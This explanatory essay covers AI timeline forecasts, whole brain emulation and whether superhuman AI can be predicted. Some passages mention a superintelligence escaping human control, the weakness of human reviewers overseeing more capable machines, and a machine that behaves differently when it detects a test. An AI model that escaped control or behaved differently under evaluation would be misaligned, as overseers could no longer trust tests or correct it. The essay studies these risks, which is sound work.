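Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and artificial systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. Similarly, the first airliner did not have to consume as much energy as the evolution of birds. In his view, the amount of computation an engineer needs depends on what the engineer knows, and a new idea can reduce it by an unpredictable factor.

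This objection is strongest against precise dates. If one idea can cut the computation required a thousandfold, the difference between an estimate of 2040 and one of 2050 means little. The objection is weaker against the argument that a century is long enough, which uses the anchors only as a generous upper estimate, because methods that need less computation than evolution did would bring strong AI sooner.

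A different weakness could make even the highest anchor too low. Evolution tested nervous systems in a world full of predators, weather and rivals, and Cotra's 10^41 leaves out the computation needed to simulate that world. Engineers who used 10^41 operations to predict today's internet text would get an extraordinarily good predictor of that text, but not a better way of judging medical research proposals, because the text contains too few reliable verdicts to learn from. Operations per second also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves around a computer, which Carlsmith notes are often the bottleneck.

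The anchors therefore answer only the objection that engineers will never have enough computation. Forecasters have to rely on judgement to answer someone who thinks the shortage is of ideas or feedback.

### Early forecasts

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about 50 years, a computer with a memory of about 10^9 bits would imitate a person so well in conversation that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. Ordinary home computers had that much memory by 2000, but none could hold such a conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which questioners chatted with a person and a machine at once. The questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so Turing's prediction about conversation was about 25 years too early.

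Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His prediction was at least 41 years too early. Simon had seen programs prove logical theorems and solve puzzles within about a decade of the field's beginning, and he assumed machines would learn to do the rest of human work at a similar rate.

Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and his own upper estimate of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the first figure in 2005, and Fugaku had passed the second by 2020. He also guessed that by 2012 neuroscientists might understand how brains learn well enough for engineers to copy the principles. That did not happen, and the networks that later succeeded relied mainly on an algorithm he had described as biologically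 unrealistic and poor at scaling to large networks. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that his paper set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, an outcome he thought less than 50% likely.

Turing and Bostrom could extrapolate hardware from a trend, but had no comparable trend for the programs. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. The predictions differed little between experts and non-experts, or between those that had already failed and those that were then current.

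That pattern is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that strong AI is 20 years away. However, the collection includes only dates that people chose to publish, and someone who expects nothing for 200 years has little reason to publish a prediction. The pattern also doesn't prove that every such prediction will fail. If strong AI does arrive, anyone who said 20 years beforehand that it was 20 years away will have been right.

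### How the wording of a survey changes the date

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people who would not otherwise publish a date. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

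The 69-year difference is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the difference by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but both groups were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. The word "occupation" probably made people imagine a particular nurse or plumber and all the odd things the job involves, while "every task" is too abstract to bring such difficulties to mind.

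The form of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought arrival would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while others gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The headline dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. They have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three people give a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of strong AI by 2047. An analyst who averages these gets 50%, and so reports 2047 as the date by which strong AI is as likely as not. An analyst who takes the middle answer gets 40% and reports a later date.

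The results are also unstable over time. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. AI Impacts noted that 14 months later, the first forecast was 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. The language models released in between had evidently surprised many researchers.

### The newest forecasts

The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closest to directly addressing whether a century is long enough. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it answered questions about an AI system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a much higher standard than median human performance on most tasks.

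The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events, gave the same 80% chance and a date of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that strong general intelligence won't arrive before 2100. If a single forecaster had given these answers, the overall chance by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. It would pass 50% in the late 2050s and reach 60% by 2065. The question was also about what a majority of the panel would agree on, and a group can remain divided for some time after a system meets the definition.

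Half a year later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave far earlier dates. They expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate of how much faster research at Anthropic had become, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress there to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

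Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance. Since the speed-up now seems to have happened, the model is probably wrong somewhere, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know where. The revision also relies heavily on one report about one company, and most of that company's best evidence is secret. Both groups follow the field closely, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference between 2027 and 2050.

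### Recent errors in both directions

Simon overestimated AI progress, but recent forecasters have more often underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

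Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, was too low. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he had assumed that the rapid progress since 2024 would slow partway back to its earlier rate. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when one from 10% to 20% would have been a better comparison.

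Researchers' forecasts were less accurate for new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

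Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI compared another group's forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the true figure was 40.7%, though the group was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

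Bold public predictions have a poor record too. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026) listed five as settled by September, and only one of them had come true: the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones.

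The forecasts that proved too low were mostly about tasks that developers can score automatically. In January 2026, Cotra forecast AI's software ability for the end of the year, and within two months she found that her forecasts looked "much too conservative". Forecasts that set dates too early were more often about whole jobs or about AI surpassing people in general. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. The size of the FrontierMath error therefore does not justify bringing every date for strong AI forward by the same proportion.

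The largest errors described here, 28 years in one direction and at least 41 in the other, are much shorter than the century the claim allows. Simon predicted 20 years, and the actual time is at least 61, more than three times as long. If the panel's 24-year estimate, from 2026 to 2050, were too short by the same factor of three, strong AI would arrive around 2098.

That margin allows for slow progress, but not for an obstacle that more time wouldn't remove. If machines can't learn research judgement without feedback that nobody can supply, doubling the time available may help very little. The record of forecasts can't rule this out, because all its successes involve abilities that engineers did manage to produce. Strong AI within a century therefore looks considerably more likely than not, and the panel's 80% by 2100 is easier to defend than the near-certainty implied by some of the extrapolations.

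## What could be known in advance about a copied human mind

A strong AI made by copying a human brain should be easier to predict than one engineered for performance, because the mind it copies already exists. If a laboratory copied the brain of a retired nurse, the staff could expect the copy to have her Portuguese, her memories of the wards and her dislike of gambling before anyone ran it. Her family could tell them what makes her angry. Most of what doctors, courts and employers have learned about people should also apply to the copy.

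The staff can also look for mistakes one part at a time by giving a simulated neuron and a real one of the same type the same input and comparing their responses. Engineers who build a machine to score well have only its specification to check it against when it does something odd in a new situation.

### The same behaviour for the same reasons

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next according to

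x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where *I* is the input and *O* the output. A second system simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if its rule of change, *f*, is also the same, apart from a relabelling of the states. A stored table of products up to 12 × 12 can stand in for a calculator until someone asks for 13 × 14, whereas a device that carries out the calculator's own steps will get that right too. In the same way, the shared rule would justify a prediction that the copy will react as the nurse would to something that has never happened to her.

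A copied brain probably cannot meet this standard strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences in the starting state growing until the outputs no longer match. But brains are also full of random noise, and people remain recognisably themselves despite it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the copy's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would always do something that the original might have done. If the nurse drinks coffee on 70 mornings out of 100 and tea on the rest, so should her copy, though nobody could predict which it would choose on a particular morning.

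The builders could copy a brain without understanding how it works, so they would predict the copy's behaviour only from what they know about the nurse and people like her. Their predictions would therefore be much weaker for situations that no person has ever been in.

### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap divides the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. The experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap mostly agreed that the microscope images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 nanometres, with slices of brain 50 nanometres thick, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that images of a human brain at a uniform resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

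Software then has to correct distortions in the images, follow each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses and identify the type of each cell. It also has to estimate properties that the images show only indirectly, such as how strongly one neuron affects another. The result is a database of neurons and connections.

Each entry in the database needs a mathematical model of how that component behaves. One of the simplest is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage *V* follows

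τ · dV/dt = V₀ − V + input

Without input, *V* drifts back to its resting value V₀ at a speed set by τ. Signals from other neurons raise or lower *V*. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends signals to its neighbours and resets. The final stage is to run all these models together, with a simulated body and surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and act on.

The builders also have to decide how much detail to include. The roadmap lists 11 levels, of which these are examples:

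| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 4 | Individual neurons, when they fire, and changing synapses |
| 5 | Also the ion channels, currents and voltages within neurons |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A brain model with little detail needs less data and far less computation than a very detailed one, but its builders must understand more about what each region does. Whether an intermediate level of detail will work depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that events at that level can be predicted without tracking finer detail. A program that emulates an old games console can ignore the electric currents in the console's chips, because only the resulting ones and zeros affect the game. Turbulent water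 has no such level, because small eddies keep altering large ones. If brains also lack one, emulation is infeasible.

Most of the workshop's participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Experimenters have changed an animal's decision about what it sensed by stimulating a single neuron. This counts against models that average over whole groups of neurons, but it doesn't show that a model has to include individual molecules.

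### How far the work has got

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, only for small animals.

| Animal | What researchers have mapped | Size | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system | 302 neurons | 1986 |
| Fruit fly, female | Brain | 139,255 neurons, over 50 million synapses | 2024 |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 neurons | 2026 |
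| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | 2025 |
| Human | About a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | About 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked | 2024 |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. Mapping the worm took John White and his colleagues about 15 years, and they had to combine images from five animals. Their map therefore describes a typical worm, but emulating a particular mind requires a map of one individual.

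FlyWire, a consortium of scientists and volunteers, produced the female fly's map by correcting the output of image-tracing software. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the male's map took 44 years of human labour, even though AI did much of the tracing. At that rate, mapping a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would take about 23 million years of labour. Costs are falling quickly, though. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing all the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger and harder to trace.

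Simulations built on the map of the fly's brain already produce recognisable behaviour. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), from the company Eon Systems, describes connecting about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons to a simulated body. The program passes signals between the brain and the body every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

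Much of this behaviour comes from outside the copied wiring. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs. The simulated brain steers them through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain, and the team set by hand how strongly each of that handful affects movement. The simulated visual system has so little influence on the fly's behaviour that Eon Systems calls it "decorative". The model also largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones. The company presents the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, and doesn't claim to have shown that wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour.

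Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, show that a lifelike performance can be misleading. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They linked 148 sensors on the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain and worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the added network.

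Eon's fly is better grounded than the sphinx, since experiments had already linked the neurons it uses to turning, grooming and feeding. But the sphinx weakens one of the main reasons for expecting a copied mind to be predictable. If success means behaving as the original would, people could mistake a well-trained imitation for a successful copy, and then trust predictions based on a brain that contributes little to the behaviour. To rule this out, they would have to compare activity inside the copy with the original's, and check that disturbing the same neurons has the same effects in both.

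### What a wiring diagram leaves out

That comparison needs data that hardly exist. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, for minutes or hours at a time. Scientists also rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings of activity from the same animal. The electron microscope images behind most diagrams show little about which receptors a synapse has or which chemicals affect it.

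The worm is the clearest case, because scientists have had its wiring diagram for 40 years and still have no faithful emulation. Its genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, chemicals that can alter how neurons respond for seconds to hours. When researchers stimulated neurons one by one and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs, the results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some signals bypass the synapses. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, has reproduced basic crawling but not the worm's full range of behaviour.

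A copy may also need more of the body than its builders expect. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord that *Nature* published in June 2026. In the fly, most of the neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensors in that part, and the central brain has only a weak influence on these loops. Nobody knows whether the same is true of people. The roadmap assumes that a copy needs the brain and only some parts of the body. If that is wrong, builders might find out only when an emulation with a crude body behaves strangely.

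These gaps may close. The 2025 report recommends learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then applying the results to larger brains. It estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so the slow progress on the worm may partly reflect a shortage of researchers. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists will take a different approach, collecting data for five years and training a model of the human brain on them. Such a model could predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's mechanism, in which case it would be a simulation.

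### A copy that is slightly wrong

Bostrom expects crude emulation to arrive before faithful emulation. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that crude emulation would produce "a distorted human-ish mind". The nurse's copy might speak fluently and know all about medicines, but lack her patience or her concern for the people in her care.

The male fly's map shows how this could happen. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in the male's brain are specific to males or differ in form from the female's, and 12% are wired differently. Yet males and females respond very differently to the same stimuli. Their sensory and motor neurons are largely the same, and the differences are concentrated in regions involved in decisions. A copy with errors in regions like these could see, speak and move normally while wanting different things from the original.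 The comparison is limited because evolution shaped the fly's differences to change its behaviour, whereas scanning errors would be more or less random and might just make the copy confused.

Some supporters of emulation think a slightly inaccurate copy is unlikely to be dangerous, because a copy accurate enough to work at all would probably have roughly the right motives. But *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes the objection that preserving someone's values might take higher fidelity than making an economically useful copy. If so, a company could have a copy it could sell as a worker before it knew how to make one that was trustworthy. Doctors know something about how brain injuries change people, but most injuries affect particular regions, while a poor scan could introduce small errors everywhere.

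### A faithful copy in an unfamiliar life

Even a perfect copy would soon have experiences that no person has had. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through 80 years in 29 days, and a five-minute wait for its supervisor's answer would feel like three and a half days. Psychologists have studied solitary confinement and old age, but nobody has observed a 500-year-old mind. Knowing the nurse would help predict how the copy behaved in its first few days of experience, but would be much less useful by its third century.

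Even people who knew each copy of a mind well might be unable to predict how a society of those copies would behave. A hospital with 10,000 nurses relies on their differences, because a bribe that tempts one will not tempt most of the others. If the hospital employed 10,000 copies of one nurse, all of them would share that nurse's weaknesses, at least until their experiences made them different.

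A copied mind would be hardest to predict after it had been edited. *Superintelligence 27* responds to the claim that people understand how emulations would perform by pointing out that they have much less idea how *modified* ones would behave. An impatient developer could make thousands of random changes to a copy, keep the versions that scored best on reasoning tests, and repeat. Since nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence or kindness, the changes that improved the scores could also alter the copy's values. After enough rounds, the copy would have become a machine built for performance, even though it started from a person.

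Ordinary people are only partly predictable too. Suppose an accountant has been honest for 30 years but has never had the chance to steal undetected. Her record is weak evidence of what she would do with that chance, and a powerful emulation might get it often. *Superintelligence 27* adds that people are often not very nice, so an accurate copy of human values is not necessarily a good result.

Copying an accountant's mind would allow a test that nobody can perform on the accountant herself. The laboratory could start her emulation 1,000 times from the same state, give it a convincing opportunity to steal, and count the thefts. If there were none, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%, provided the copy did not realise it was a test. That is far better evidence than any employer has about an employee. But if 10,000 copies were at work, a rate of 0.3%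 would still mean about 30 thefts each time they all had such a chance. Engineers can run the same kind of test on a language model, because it is also software that can be restarted from the same state.

### The case for emulation first

Anna Salamon, a researcher on AI risk, reported that most participants in a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulating human brains would be a safer way to reach AGI. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she suggested that people could use existing psychology to choose whom to copy, and could design institutions that give emulations good reasons to cooperate. Emulations could also run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor later AI systems that were less like people.

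In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said that emulation was not a stable end point but might help people build safe AI. Shulman (2012) argued in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that, with plenty of computation, the first emulations could multiply extremely quickly, think faster than people and create successors more capable than themselves. It would therefore be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the human population.

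Developing emulations first would mean two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and a later one to engineered AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to engineered AI carries a 20% risk of disaster and moving to emulations carries 5%. If the later move to engineered AI then carries a risk *r*, the chance of getting through both is 0.95 × (1 − *r*). That exceeds 80% only if *r* is below about 16%, so emulations would have to reduce the later risk by at least a fifth for this route to be safer. They might, since emulated supervisors that think as fast as the new machines would have more chance to respond. In discussing Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 27* similarly concludes that emulation probably makes the first transition safer but that its effect over both is unclear.

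### What unfinished work could produce

Bostrom's main warning was that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, meaning machines that borrow some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain, before anyone had an emulation. If neuroscientists discovered how the brain stores a new memory without damaging old ones, an AI company could add the method to its own system years before anyone could copy a person. The system would become more capable, but there would be no original to compare it with and no reason to expect it to inherit anyone's motives.

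Eth, in *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence* (2017), recounts Bostrom's argument that brain-inspired AI is the least safe of the three routes, since such a machine would be messier than one designed from scratch and would lack the human character of an emulation. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be bad. It adds that a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

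Eth looked for research that would help emulation more than its rival, and proposed extremely small probes for recording from neurons. But a company looking for a useful technique could use the probes too, and it would probably finish first, because it may need only a few measurements while an emulation needs them from an entire brain.

There has been little sign so far of the spillover Bostrom feared, as connectomes have contributed little to AI's recent progress. Emulation research therefore looks less dangerous than it did in 2014, but engineered AI has also moved far ahead without needing advances in neuroscience first. For emulation to arrive first, people would have to hold back engineered AI for a long time or speed up neuroscience enormously. AI is the most likely means of speeding up neuroscience, and the faster it could map a human brain, the closer it might already be to strong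 AI.

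## The view that a mind built to surpass humans cannot be predicted

Engineered AI is so far ahead of brain emulation that the first strong AI will probably have no human original to compare it with. Some writers go further and argue that nobody could predict a machine built to surpass people, however closely they studied it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes one version of this view to people who expect a superintelligence to escape human control and think nobody can predict precisely what would follow. Some of their arguments concern how such a machine would work inside, and others concern its aims or its next move.

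### A score does not fix a mechanism

Suppose a company wants a program that identifies leap years, and tests each submission on every year from 1901 to 2099. One programmer's program counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. Another's follows the calendar's full rule, under which a year ending in 00 counts only if it is divisible by 400. Both programs pass all 199 tests, because the only year ending in 00 in that range is 2000, which is divisible by 400. They give different answers for 2100, but the company could not tell from the test results which of the two programs it had bought.

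"Better than people" is an even looser requirement because it sets only a minimum. Suppose a doctor answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. To copy her, a machine must give the same 100 answers, including her ten mistakes, but it could beat her with any of the roughly 2.1 trillion sets of answers that get at least 91 right. Its builders might be certain that it will beat the doctor without knowing which questions it will get wrong.

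When every question on a test has a single right answer, a machine's possible sets of answers narrow as it improves, since only one set earns a perfect score. Anyone who knows the answers will therefore find a nearly perfect machine easier to predict than a mediocre one. Much intellectual work has no single right answer. Thousands of different hospital designs might be better than the best architect's, and requiring a machine to beat the architect doesn't favour any of them.

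Even a long record of a machine's behaviour may not reveal what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses whichever of two treatments it expects to work best for its patients. Its estimates of how well each treatment works are exact for the population it was trained on, where two in five patients have good blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The system's choice for these patients depends on its internal model of why the treatments work, and at least two such models fit all of its training data.

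| | Treatment A succeeds for | Treatment B succeeds for |
|---|---|---|
| Training population, under either model | 2 types in 5 | 3 types in 5 |
| With the second drug, under one model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, under the other model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with one model would choose B for the new patients, and a system with the other would choose A. The training records cover people whose blood pressure was already good, so they don't establish how the other three types would respond after a drug changed their blood pressure. An observer who knows the system's aim and has watched every decision still can't predict its choice.

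Bellot and colleagues also prove a condition under which an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, B worked for all the training patients with good blood pressure, and A worked for only half of them. Two fifths of the training patients had good blood pressure. By their formula, if more than two thirds had, the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. Prediction therefore improves as the new setting resembles the old one more closely. The proof assumes that the system understands its training environment and always chooses what it expects to work best, which real systems do only approximately.

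### How wide the range of minds is

In 1984 Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, proposed mapping the space of possible minds. In a passage that Big Think quotes, he pointed to the differences between adults and infants, between people, chimpanzees and mice, and between identical computers running different programs. According to *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman thought this space had many discontinuities and was neither a smooth scale nor a simple division between things with minds and things without. If so, nobody can work out what an unfamiliar mind is like by placing it between two familiar ones.

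Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). On his map of possible minds, all human beings fit inside a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, which at least shares some of our molecular machinery. He concluded that it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" will want, as if they were a natural group like people. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible descriptions a trillion bits long, so a claim about every mind of that size has an enormous number of chances to be false.

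Bostrom uses the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill to show how narrow our ordinary experience of minds is. Their personalities seem very different, but someone who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose. He adds that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, reputation or anything else that evolved creatures care about, and that one whose only goal was to count grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values.

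Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's ability and its aims are independent. A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom answers that even if moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever it takes to grasp those truths. He allows some exceptions, such as that a very simple system could not hold complicated aims, and that one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

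*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on different grounds. It argues that a complete separation of intelligence from values is highly unrealistic because, in living things, the knowledge and values that serve survival and growth evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may be true of organisms, but Bostrom's thesis is about which minds could exist. The same knowledge can serve different goals, as when a chemist uses it to make medicines or poisons.

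The objection is stronger against the further inference that, because almost any aim is possible, nobody can say which aims are likely. Nearly all possible sequences of a thousand characters are gibberish, yet people expect the next letter from their bank to be readable. To predict a trained machine, people need to know which minds its training tends to produce, and they can't learn that from the number of possible minds.

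In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith compares two pictures of training. In one, training works as though someone generated networks with random weights, kept those that performed as well as the trained model, and picked one of them at random. In the other, the result also depends on the path training takes, because training changes a network in small steps and may be unable to reach some designs that way. Evolution plausibly has the same limitation. In both pictures, the machine comes from a far smaller range of possible minds than Yudkowsky's map covers, and training on human writing may narrow that range further.

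Neither picture shows which aims the machine will have. Developers could learn something by retraining the same model from a different random start and checking whether its aims changed. But *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, says that a theory that could predict a system's effective aims from its training would be an important advance. Without one, developers have to rely on rough expectations and tests. The wide range of possibilities is a good reason not to assume that a capable machine will have human aims, but it does little to show that its aims could be anything at all.

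### Beyond the best human examples

Developers usually find a machine's mistakes by comparing its answers with an expert's. This stops working well once the machine is better than the expert. Suppose a reviewer answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the machine answers 99% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 10.8% of the questions, and the reviewer will be wrong in 11 out of 12 of those cases. The reviewer will also miss a tenth of the machine's errors by making the same mistake. If the same things tend to mislead both of them, the reviewer will miss more.

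*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to a toddler supervising an adult helper. The adult is useful because they are more capable, but the toddler is a poor judge of their work for the same reason. Forecasters have a related difficulty because many of their scales are based on human performance. METR's time horizons, for example, can't cover a task that no person can do.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A program can verify a proof that no mathematician could have written, and a patient's recovery is evidence for a treatment that the doctors don't understand. Developers can also compare machines with one another. Chess engines passed the best human players long ago, and people still measure their progress by having new engines play old ones. A machine's ability is hardest to judge where nobody can check the answer and the result takes decades to appear, as with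 advice on pension reform. People may use a machine for such advice for years without knowing how capable it is.

### Vinge's argument

As a young man, the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the website LessWrong, quotes Vinge's recollection that the magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

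Later writers turned this into an argument about chess. Anyone who always knew which move Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, was about to make could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers were weaker players than their machine, so they could not have known its moves in advance. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents a general version as a proof by contradiction:

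1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person by definition, so the supposition is false.

Whether someone who can predict a machine's decisions must be as smart as the machine depends on how they make the predictions. Someone who runs a copy of the machine on the same input and reads the output will predict correctly without becoming any smarter. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader commented there that someone could in principle work through Deep Blue's program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so working through one second of its search at one position a minute would take about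 380 years.

Running a copy counts as prediction in one useful sense, since the builders can learn what the machine would do before it does it. Engineers routinely test software this way. But the builders need to know the input in advance, and nobody knows what a machine will encounter over the next ten years. If the machine's choices depend on random numbers, the builders need many runs and learn only how often it makes each choice. They may also learn what it would do without understanding why, and then they couldn't say what it would do if the input were slightly different. A machine that can tell a test from the real situation might also behave differently in the test.

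The proof also shows less than its conclusion suggests. It assumes that a person can predict the machine's decisions in general, so refuting that assumption shows only that the person must get some of them wrong. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance. An ordinary chess player can foresee many of an engine's moves, such as recapturing a queen. The proof therefore doesn't rule out statistical prediction, though the correct predictions may not be the important ones. A player who correctly guesses 38 of an engine's 40 moves may lose because of the other two, since the moves that a weaker player can't foresee include the ones that make the engine stronger.

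Superior intelligence is not always enough to make a system unpredictable, nor is it necessary. If a task is simple enough, people already know the best moves. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than a careful ten-year-old, and a superintelligence playing to win would choose from the same short list of moves. People also fail to predict systems less capable than themselves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a weaker system may look for solutions in places that people find hard to search.

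Vinge's argument also applies regardless of how the smarter mind came about. Examples include a brain emulation that someone has sped up or edited until it outthinks everyone, and Kasparov when he played amateurs.

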